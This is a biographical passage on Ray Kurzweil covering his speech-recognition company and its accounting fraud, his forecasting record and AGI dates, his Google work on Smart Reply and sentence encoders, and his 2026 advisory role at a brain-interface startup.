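The Advanced Technology Program, a federal scheme for risky industrial research, supported the company's work on continuous speech recognition, which accepts words spoken without pauses. From March 1994 to February 1997, it paid $1.734 million of the project's $2.398 million cost, or 72 percent. The project aimed to let people control a word processor in ordinary language. Users would not have to memorize exact commands, because the software would pick out key words and accept different wordings of the same request.

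The company built a working prototype for Microsoft Word and later received four patents. One covers a method for telling dictation from commands, so that spoken commands are not typed into the document. The first product, Voice Commands, came out in September 1997, but it handled only commands, and customers also wanted continuous dictation. Its successor, Voice Xpress, handled both. It had sold 150,000 copies by 1999 and held about a quarter of the world market.

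The Advanced Technology Program gave the project three stars out of four and concluded that the company would probably not have advanced its speech technology without the grant. It also called the work too risky for private investors. But the company had raised about $24 million from the public seven months before the grant began, and IBM was developing continuous speech recognition itself. By early 1998, IBM's programs could recognize speech with more than 95 percent accuracy, according to *Let's Talk!* (Gross, Judge and colleagues, 1998). The grant probably helped the company keep up, but continuous dictation would have arrived without it.

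Kurzweil used Voice Xpress to dictate part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, at around a hundred words a minute. In *Q&A with Kurzweil's Ray Kurzweil* (1998), he said that personal computers had become fast enough for continuous speech only in the previous six months. More than 15 years earlier, he had founded the company to make a voice-activated word processor. This was a long wait for someone who used forecasts to time his inventions, but the company was able to sell its medical products in the meantime.

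### The accounting fraud

In the early 1990s the company's president, Bernard Bradstreet, wanted to sell its shares to the public. Investment bankers were unlikely to handle the sale unless the company showed several profitable quarters in a row, so he set sales targets and pressed the staff to meet them. *United States v. Campbell* (Stahl, 1998), the appeal court's opinion, describes what followed.

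Some salespeople forged customers' signatures on orders near the end of a quarter. Other customers really did sign, but only on condition that something else happened first, such as a purchase by a third party. The company recorded both kinds as completed sales and kept the conditions in side letters that the auditors never saw. It sent goods to a storage facility so that they appeared to have gone to customers. When the auditors wrote to customers to check the sales, employees forged the replies. At one point, staff moved the hidden stock to more distant sites in rented trucks, according to the complaint summarized in the SEC's *Bernard F. Bradstreet* (2003). (The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates American stock markets.)

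The public offering closed on 17 August 1993 and raised $10 million to $15 million more than a private sale of stock would have. The SEC alleged that the scheme involved more than 80 transactions and overstated revenue by more than $8 million in 1993 and 1994, allowing the company to report a profit while it was losing nearly $8 million. On 28 April 1994, the company announced that it was reviewing its accounts. Its shares, which had traded as high as $14.25 earlier that year, fell below $3 within months.

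In May 1996 a jury convicted Bradstreet and the head of sales, Thomas Campbell, of conspiracy, securities fraud and falsifying company records. That December the judge sentenced Bradstreet to 33 months in prison and Campbell to 18, and ordered Bradstreet to repay $2.3 million, according to the SEC's *United States v. Bernard F. Bradstreet, et al* (1996). The treasurer, Debra Murray, pleaded guilty, testified for the government and received three years' probation. The jury acquitted the vice president for operations, David Earl, who later settled the SEC's civil case by accepting a ban on serving as an officer or director of any public company.

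Bradstreet appealed, and in January 1998 the appeal court upheld his convictions but threw out his sentence as too lenient. The federal guideline range was 51 to 63 months, and the trial judge had gone lower because he regarded the fraud as a single lapse in an otherwise exemplary life. The appeal court held that Bradstreet was not eligible for that leniency because he had also testified dishonestly at his trial, and it sent the case back for a new sentence.

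Kurzweil held senior positions throughout the fraud. He was chairman from 1982 to 1995, chief executive until 1991 and then co-chief executive until November 1994, according to Kurzweil Applied Intelligence's *Proxy Statement* (1996). He was also chief technology officer from the start. Shareholders filed five lawsuits, which the court combined into one, and some of them named Kurzweil as a defendant alongside Bradstreet, the company, its underwriters and its former auditors. The company settled in 1995 for $7.25 million in stock and $250,000 in cash.

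Neither the SEC nor federal prosecutors accused Kurzweil of wrongdoing. The SEC sued Bradstreet, Campbell, Murray and Earl, and prosecutors charged the same four. The SEC also issued orders against the company and three of its accounting employees. The Justice Department closed its investigation of the company without taking action. As chairman and co-chief executive, Kurzweil still shared responsibility for overseeing a company that reported false profits for nearly two years.

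### Lernout & Hauspie and ScanSoft

By 1996 the company was short of money. Its auditors doubted that it could stay in business, and in May it sold 1.3 million new shares at $2 each to fund its operations. Lernout & Hauspie, a Belgian speech technology firm, bought it in 1997 for $53 million. Kurzweil had held less than 3 percent of the stock in June 1996, including his options, so he would have received little of that money unless his stake had since grown substantially. Microsoft invested $45 million in Lernout & Hauspie in 1997, partly because of the work Kurzweil's company had done on speech software for Windows.

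In 2000 Lernout & Hauspie also bought Dragon Systems, for $580 million in its own stock. Lernout & Hauspie soon collapsed in a massive fraud (Farrell, 2013, *Jury clears bank in lawsuit*), and Dragon's founders lost what they had been promised. In 2001 ScanSoft bought Lernout & Hauspie's speech recognition technology in a court sale for $39.5 million, less than Lernout & Hauspie had paid for Kurzweil's company alone. ScanSoft had grown out of Kurzweil's first OCR business, so his work on print and his work on speech ended up with the same owner.

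## Forecaster and Google researcher

Kurzweil began forecasting to avoid launching a product before the technology it needed was ready. Suppose a pocket reading machine needs $8,000 worth of chips today, but will sell only if the chips cost $1,000. If the price halves every 18 months, the chips will cost $1,000 after three halvings, or four and a half years. The inventor can write the software in the meantime and launch when the chips are cheap enough.

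This method works best when the inventor already knows what the machine has to compute and is only waiting for the price to fall. In the late 1980s, Kurzweil began extending the same curves decades ahead to predict machines that nobody knew how to build.

### Trading software, a website and five books

Kurzweil founded Kurzweil Technologies in 1995. It grew out of his work since 1993 advising other technology firms, for example on buying and licensing patents. The company became the parent of his later ventures, including a subsidiary that turned AARON, the artist Harold Cohen's painting program, into a Windows screensaver.

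In 1999 he started FatKat to make stock market decisions. According to *Kurzweil Technologies, Inc*, its software began with sets of rules for buying and selling, learned from successful decisions and eliminated rules that led to poor ones. It could also combine good rules into new ones, a technique called a genetic algorithm because it resembles breeding. FatKat raised $6 million from private investors in 2000 and 2001. In 2005 Kurzweil reported returns of 50 to 100 percent for the previous two years, and his hedge fund began trading in 2006.

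Kurzweil reported the returns himself, and software of this kind can easily favor trading rules that were only lucky. If 1,000 worthless rules each have an even chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 will beat it five years in a row. A genetic algorithm will keep those 31 and breed from them unless its makers test the rules on fresh data.

In 2001 Kurzweil launched KurzweilAI.net, a website about AI and other advanced technologies. It had a daily newsletter, an archive of more than 500 articles by 70 authors, and an animated hostess called Ramona that could hold a simple conversation. Kurzweil expected characters like Ramona to become personal assistants. He also wrongly predicted that by 2020 people would use computers only through voice and gestures.

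Kurzweil reached a wider audience through five books on machine intelligence. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess players by 2000, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) introduced his "law of accelerating returns" and listed forecasts for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) argued in full for his best-known predicted dates. *How to Create a Mind* (2012) presented his theory of how the brain works, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) revisited his forecasts.

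### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. He has kept to the first date since at least 1999, when he wrote that by 2029 machines would routinely pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone.

He explained his reasoning in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009). He argued that people expect change to continue in a straight line, but computing grows by doubling. Counting up by one takes you to 30 in thirty steps, while doubling takes you past a billion. He compared a 2009 cell phone with the IBM 7094 he had shared at MIT. The phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, so a dollar bought a billion times as much computing. He expected another billion-fold gain in the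 next 25 years.

Kurzweil's forecast of 30 more doublings in 25 years requires a much faster pace than before. Counting from his arrival at MIT in 1965, the first 30 took 44 years, or about 18 months each. The next 30 would have to average ten months each. At the old pace, 25 years would bring about 17 doublings, a gain of roughly 130,000-fold. Kurzweil argues that progress speeds up because engineers use each generation of technology to build the next. His figures for the past do show this. He put the gain over the previous century at a trillion-fold, which is 40 doublings at an average of two and a half years each.

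Kurzweil estimated that simulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by 2019. He thought the software needed for intelligence would come from neuroscience. He said that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and that researchers had already simulated about 20 regions of the brain. He predicted that by 2029 they would know enough to copy the brain's basic methods.

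The software part of this argument has held up less well than the hardware part. Large language models, the systems that have made 2029 look plausible, are neural networks that learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. Their developers needed the cheap computing Kurzweil had foreseen but did not get their methods from brain scans.

Assessments of Kurzweil's overall record differ. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his own predictions and judged 127 of them, or 86 percent, entirely or essentially correct. Forbes looked at twelve of his predictions for 2009 and found one correct, four partly correct and seven wrong. One of the wrong predictions was in his own field. He had expected people to create most text by continuous speech recognition. He could also grade himself generously. When a Newsweek writer pointed out that no supercomputer had reached the speed he predicted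 for 2009, he replied that he counted Google as one giant supercomputer.

Kurzweil has said little in his latest statements about the danger that AI might harm people. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he presented AI as a way for humans to expand themselves: "It did not come from Mars. We created that." He argued earlier, mainly about nanotechnology and engineered viruses, that only a totalitarian state could stop such research. He believes a ban would drive it underground and deprive responsible scientists of the means of defence, so he favours regulation and giving defensive technologies the highest priority. But a merger with AI can protect people only once it has happened, and by his dates, human-level machines will exist for 16 years before the Singularity. He expects them to keep improving throughout that period.

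### The job at Google

Kurzweil started at Google on 17 December 2012 as a director of engineering working on machine learning and language, according to Engadget's *Ray Kurzweil becomes a Googler, named Director of Engineering* (2012). He was 64 and had run his own companies for most of his life. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had worked with him on special projects and talked with him about AI. Page offered him the independence he was used to, with "Google-scale resources," as Kurzweil recalled in an interview excerpted in insideHPC's *Kurzweil* (2014). They agreed on a one-sentence job description: to bring natural language understanding to Google.

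*How to Create a Mind* had come out a month earlier. In it, Kurzweil argues that the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, consists of about 300 million similar pattern recognizers arranged in a hierarchy. In reading, the lowest recognizers respond to strokes, the next to letters and the next to words. Signals also travel downward, so if a smudge hides a letter, the word-level recognizers can indicate which letter to expect. He thought a computer with the same design could learn to think.

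The philosopher Colin McGinn thought that pattern recognition might explain perception but not reasoning, emotion or imagination. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that the theory was new only in name and needed a working computer model to support it. At Google, Kurzweil had the means to build such a model, at least for language.

### Choosing a reply to an email

His group's best-documented product was a new version of Smart Reply, which offers a few short answers to an email so that the user can respond with a tap. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the original, which another Google team had built. The original helped with 10 percent of all mobile replies in Inbox, a Google email app. But it took a lot of computing because it processed each email, and then the possible replies, word by word.

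*Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2017) instead described a system that searched a fixed list of replies, which the team had selected from millions of common messages. The system turned every reply into a vector, or list of numbers, in advance. When an email arrived, it only had to turn the email into a vector and look for the replies that fitted best.

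The system had learned a list of 320 numbers for each word and short phrase. To make a vector for a message, it first added up the lists for the words and phrases in it. Adding up single words alone would give "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same total, but including phrases such as "dog bites" preserves some of the word order. A small neural network then converted the total into a final vector of 500 numbers. Emails and replies had separate networks.

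The score of a reply is the dot product of the two vectors: multiply each number in one by the matching number in the other, and add the results. Take an email with the vector (2, 1) and three replies with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −2). Their scores are

2×1 + 1×0 = 2

2×0 + 1×1 = 1

2×1 + 1×(−2) = 0

The system learned good vectors from about 300 million real pairs of emails and replies, which it processed in small batches. For each email, the reply its recipient actually wrote was the right answer, and the other replies in the batch served as wrong ones. The system turned the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If the true reply in the example is the one that scored 2, its probability is

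e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) ≈ 0.67

Training adjusts the networks to push this number up. If the true reply's score rises to 3 and the others stay the same, its probability rises to about 0.84.

This design also reduces the computation needed for training. For a batch of 50 pairs, the system computes 100 vectors and gets all 2,500 scores by multiplying two tables of numbers once. A "joint" network, which examines an email and a reply together, would have to run 2,500 times. The joint network was slightly more accurate with batches of the same size, but the dot-product system could use larger batches, and with them it became the more accurate of the two. In a test with one true reply among 100, the dot-product system ranked the true one first 52 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for random guessing.

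Henderson and colleagues then tried successive versions on Inbox users and compared them with the original Smart Reply:

| Version | Click rate, original = 100% | Delay, original = 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Joint network scores every reply | too slow to try | 500% |
| Dot product makes a shortlist, joint network ranks it | 67% | 10% |
| Extra points for common replies | 88% | 10% |
| Better choice of training data; separate scoring of features such as the subject line | 104% | 10% |
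| Dot product alone | 104% | 2% |
| Faster, approximate search | 104% | 1% |

The extra points corrected a side effect of the training. Common replies such as "Yes, I did" often appeared as wrong answers to other people's emails, so the system had learned to rank them lower. When asked whether a document had been printed, it ranked "It's printed" higher, an accurate reply that fewer people would choose.

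The final version was about 100 times faster than the original. It also raised clicks by 4 percent, which Henderson and colleagues fairly summarize as only "the same quality." Speed was the commercially important improvement because it let Google bring Smart Reply from Inbox to the much larger Gmail in May 2017.

### How much of the theory was in it

Henderson and colleagues cite *How to Create a Mind* and say they adopted the hierarchical structure it describes. In *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*, Strope and Kurzweil (2017) also present the system as a hierarchy inspired by how people understand language, but the hierarchy they describe has only two levels. The lower level scores replies from each part of the email separately, such as the body or the subject line, and the upper level combines the results. Unlike in Kurzweil's account of the brain, signals do not travel back down when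 the system reads an email.

It is also hard to tell how much the hierarchy helped. The team introduced it to live users together with better training data, so the rise in clicks from 88 to 104 percent reflects both changes. Most of the gain in speed came from computing the reply vectors in advance, which does not depend on any theory of the brain. Kurzweil's group at Google built neural networks, although in his book he had been unimpressed by them and preferred the statistical methods he had used for speech recognition.

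Strope and Kurzweil asked whether the vectors captured meaning, and pointed out that the system could find fitting replies that shared no keywords with the email. This is some evidence of understanding, but of a narrow kind, since the system could only choose replies from its list and not write new sentences.

### Sentence vectors and Talk to Books

The group next made vectors for general use. In *Universal Sentence Encoder*, Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018) released software that turned any English sentence into a vector of 512 numbers, called a sentence embedding. Sentences with similar meanings had similar vectors. One version averaged the vectors of words and word pairs and passed the result through a neural network. It was fast even on long sentences. The other used the transformer, a design that other researchers, mostly at Google, had introduced in 2017. In a transformer, each word's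 vector depends on all the other words in the sentence. This version was usually more accurate, but the computation it needed grew with the square of the sentence's length.

The main benefit was that other developers needed far fewer labelled examples. In one test, programs had to judge whether phrases from film reviews were positive or negative. After training on 1,000 examples, a program that used the transformer vectors got 85 percent right, while one without ready-made vectors got 68 percent right and needed all 67,000 examples to reach 85 percent.

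In *Introducing Semantic Experiences with Talk to Books and Semantris*, Kurzweil and Bernstein (2018) announced two public demonstrations. Semantris was a word-association game. Talk to Books searched every sentence in more than 100,000 books for good responses to a user's question, using models trained on a billion conversation-like pairs of sentences. Because it scored each sentence alone, it could return a sentence out of context.

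Large language models have since superseded these systems. They write a new reply instead of picking one from a list, answer questions about a book in their own words, and can often judge a film review from a plain instruction, with no training examples. They have also largely replaced the practice of building a separate small model for each language task. Vectors survive mainly in search, where software uses them to find relevant passages, often to supply to a language model. Large language models are based on the transformer, which Kurzweil's group adopted but did not invent.

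### Credit within the team

Kurzweil is listed last of nine authors on the Smart Reply paper and last of thirteen on *Universal Sentence Encoder*. In computer science, that place often goes to the head of the group. The Kurzweil Library's *Google rolls out new 'smart reply' machine-learning email software* (2017), from his own website, credits the new Smart Reply to a team he headed. Balint Miklos and László Lukács, two of his coauthors on the Smart Reply paper, had also worked on the original version, which Kurzweil did not help write up.

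The acknowledgements for Talk to Books show the division of labour most clearly. Kurzweil and Bernstein list Kurzweil among 13 developers, but they credit Brian Strope and Yun-Hsuan Sung with leading the work on the core search technology, and Sanjiv Kumar and two colleagues with leading the work on fast matching. Strope, Sung and Kumar also co-wrote the Smart Reply paper. Kurzweil can reasonably take credit for leading the group, choosing language as its problem and supplying the idea of hierarchy. His colleagues seem to have done most of the engineering that made the products fast and accurate.

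### "AI Visionary"

Kurzweil still works at Google, where his title is now "Principal Researcher and AI Visionary," according to his publisher, Penguin Random House. The title suggests, but does not confirm, that he no longer runs an engineering team.

In September 2026 he also became an adviser to Subsense, a California startup trying to connect brains to computers without surgery. A patient would inhale tiny charged particles through the nose. Once the particles reached the brain, a cap with magnetic coils would control them to stimulate nerve cells or read the cells' activity. Subsense (2026) announced that Kurzweil would advise on its long-term plans, including uses beyond medicine. The work fits his forecast that humans will merge with AI, and he had told Congress in 2003 that such particles would be better than surgical implants.

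At the launch event he said the eventual aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). The cap on display was a non-working mock-up. Subsense had raised $27 million and was still experimenting on mice.
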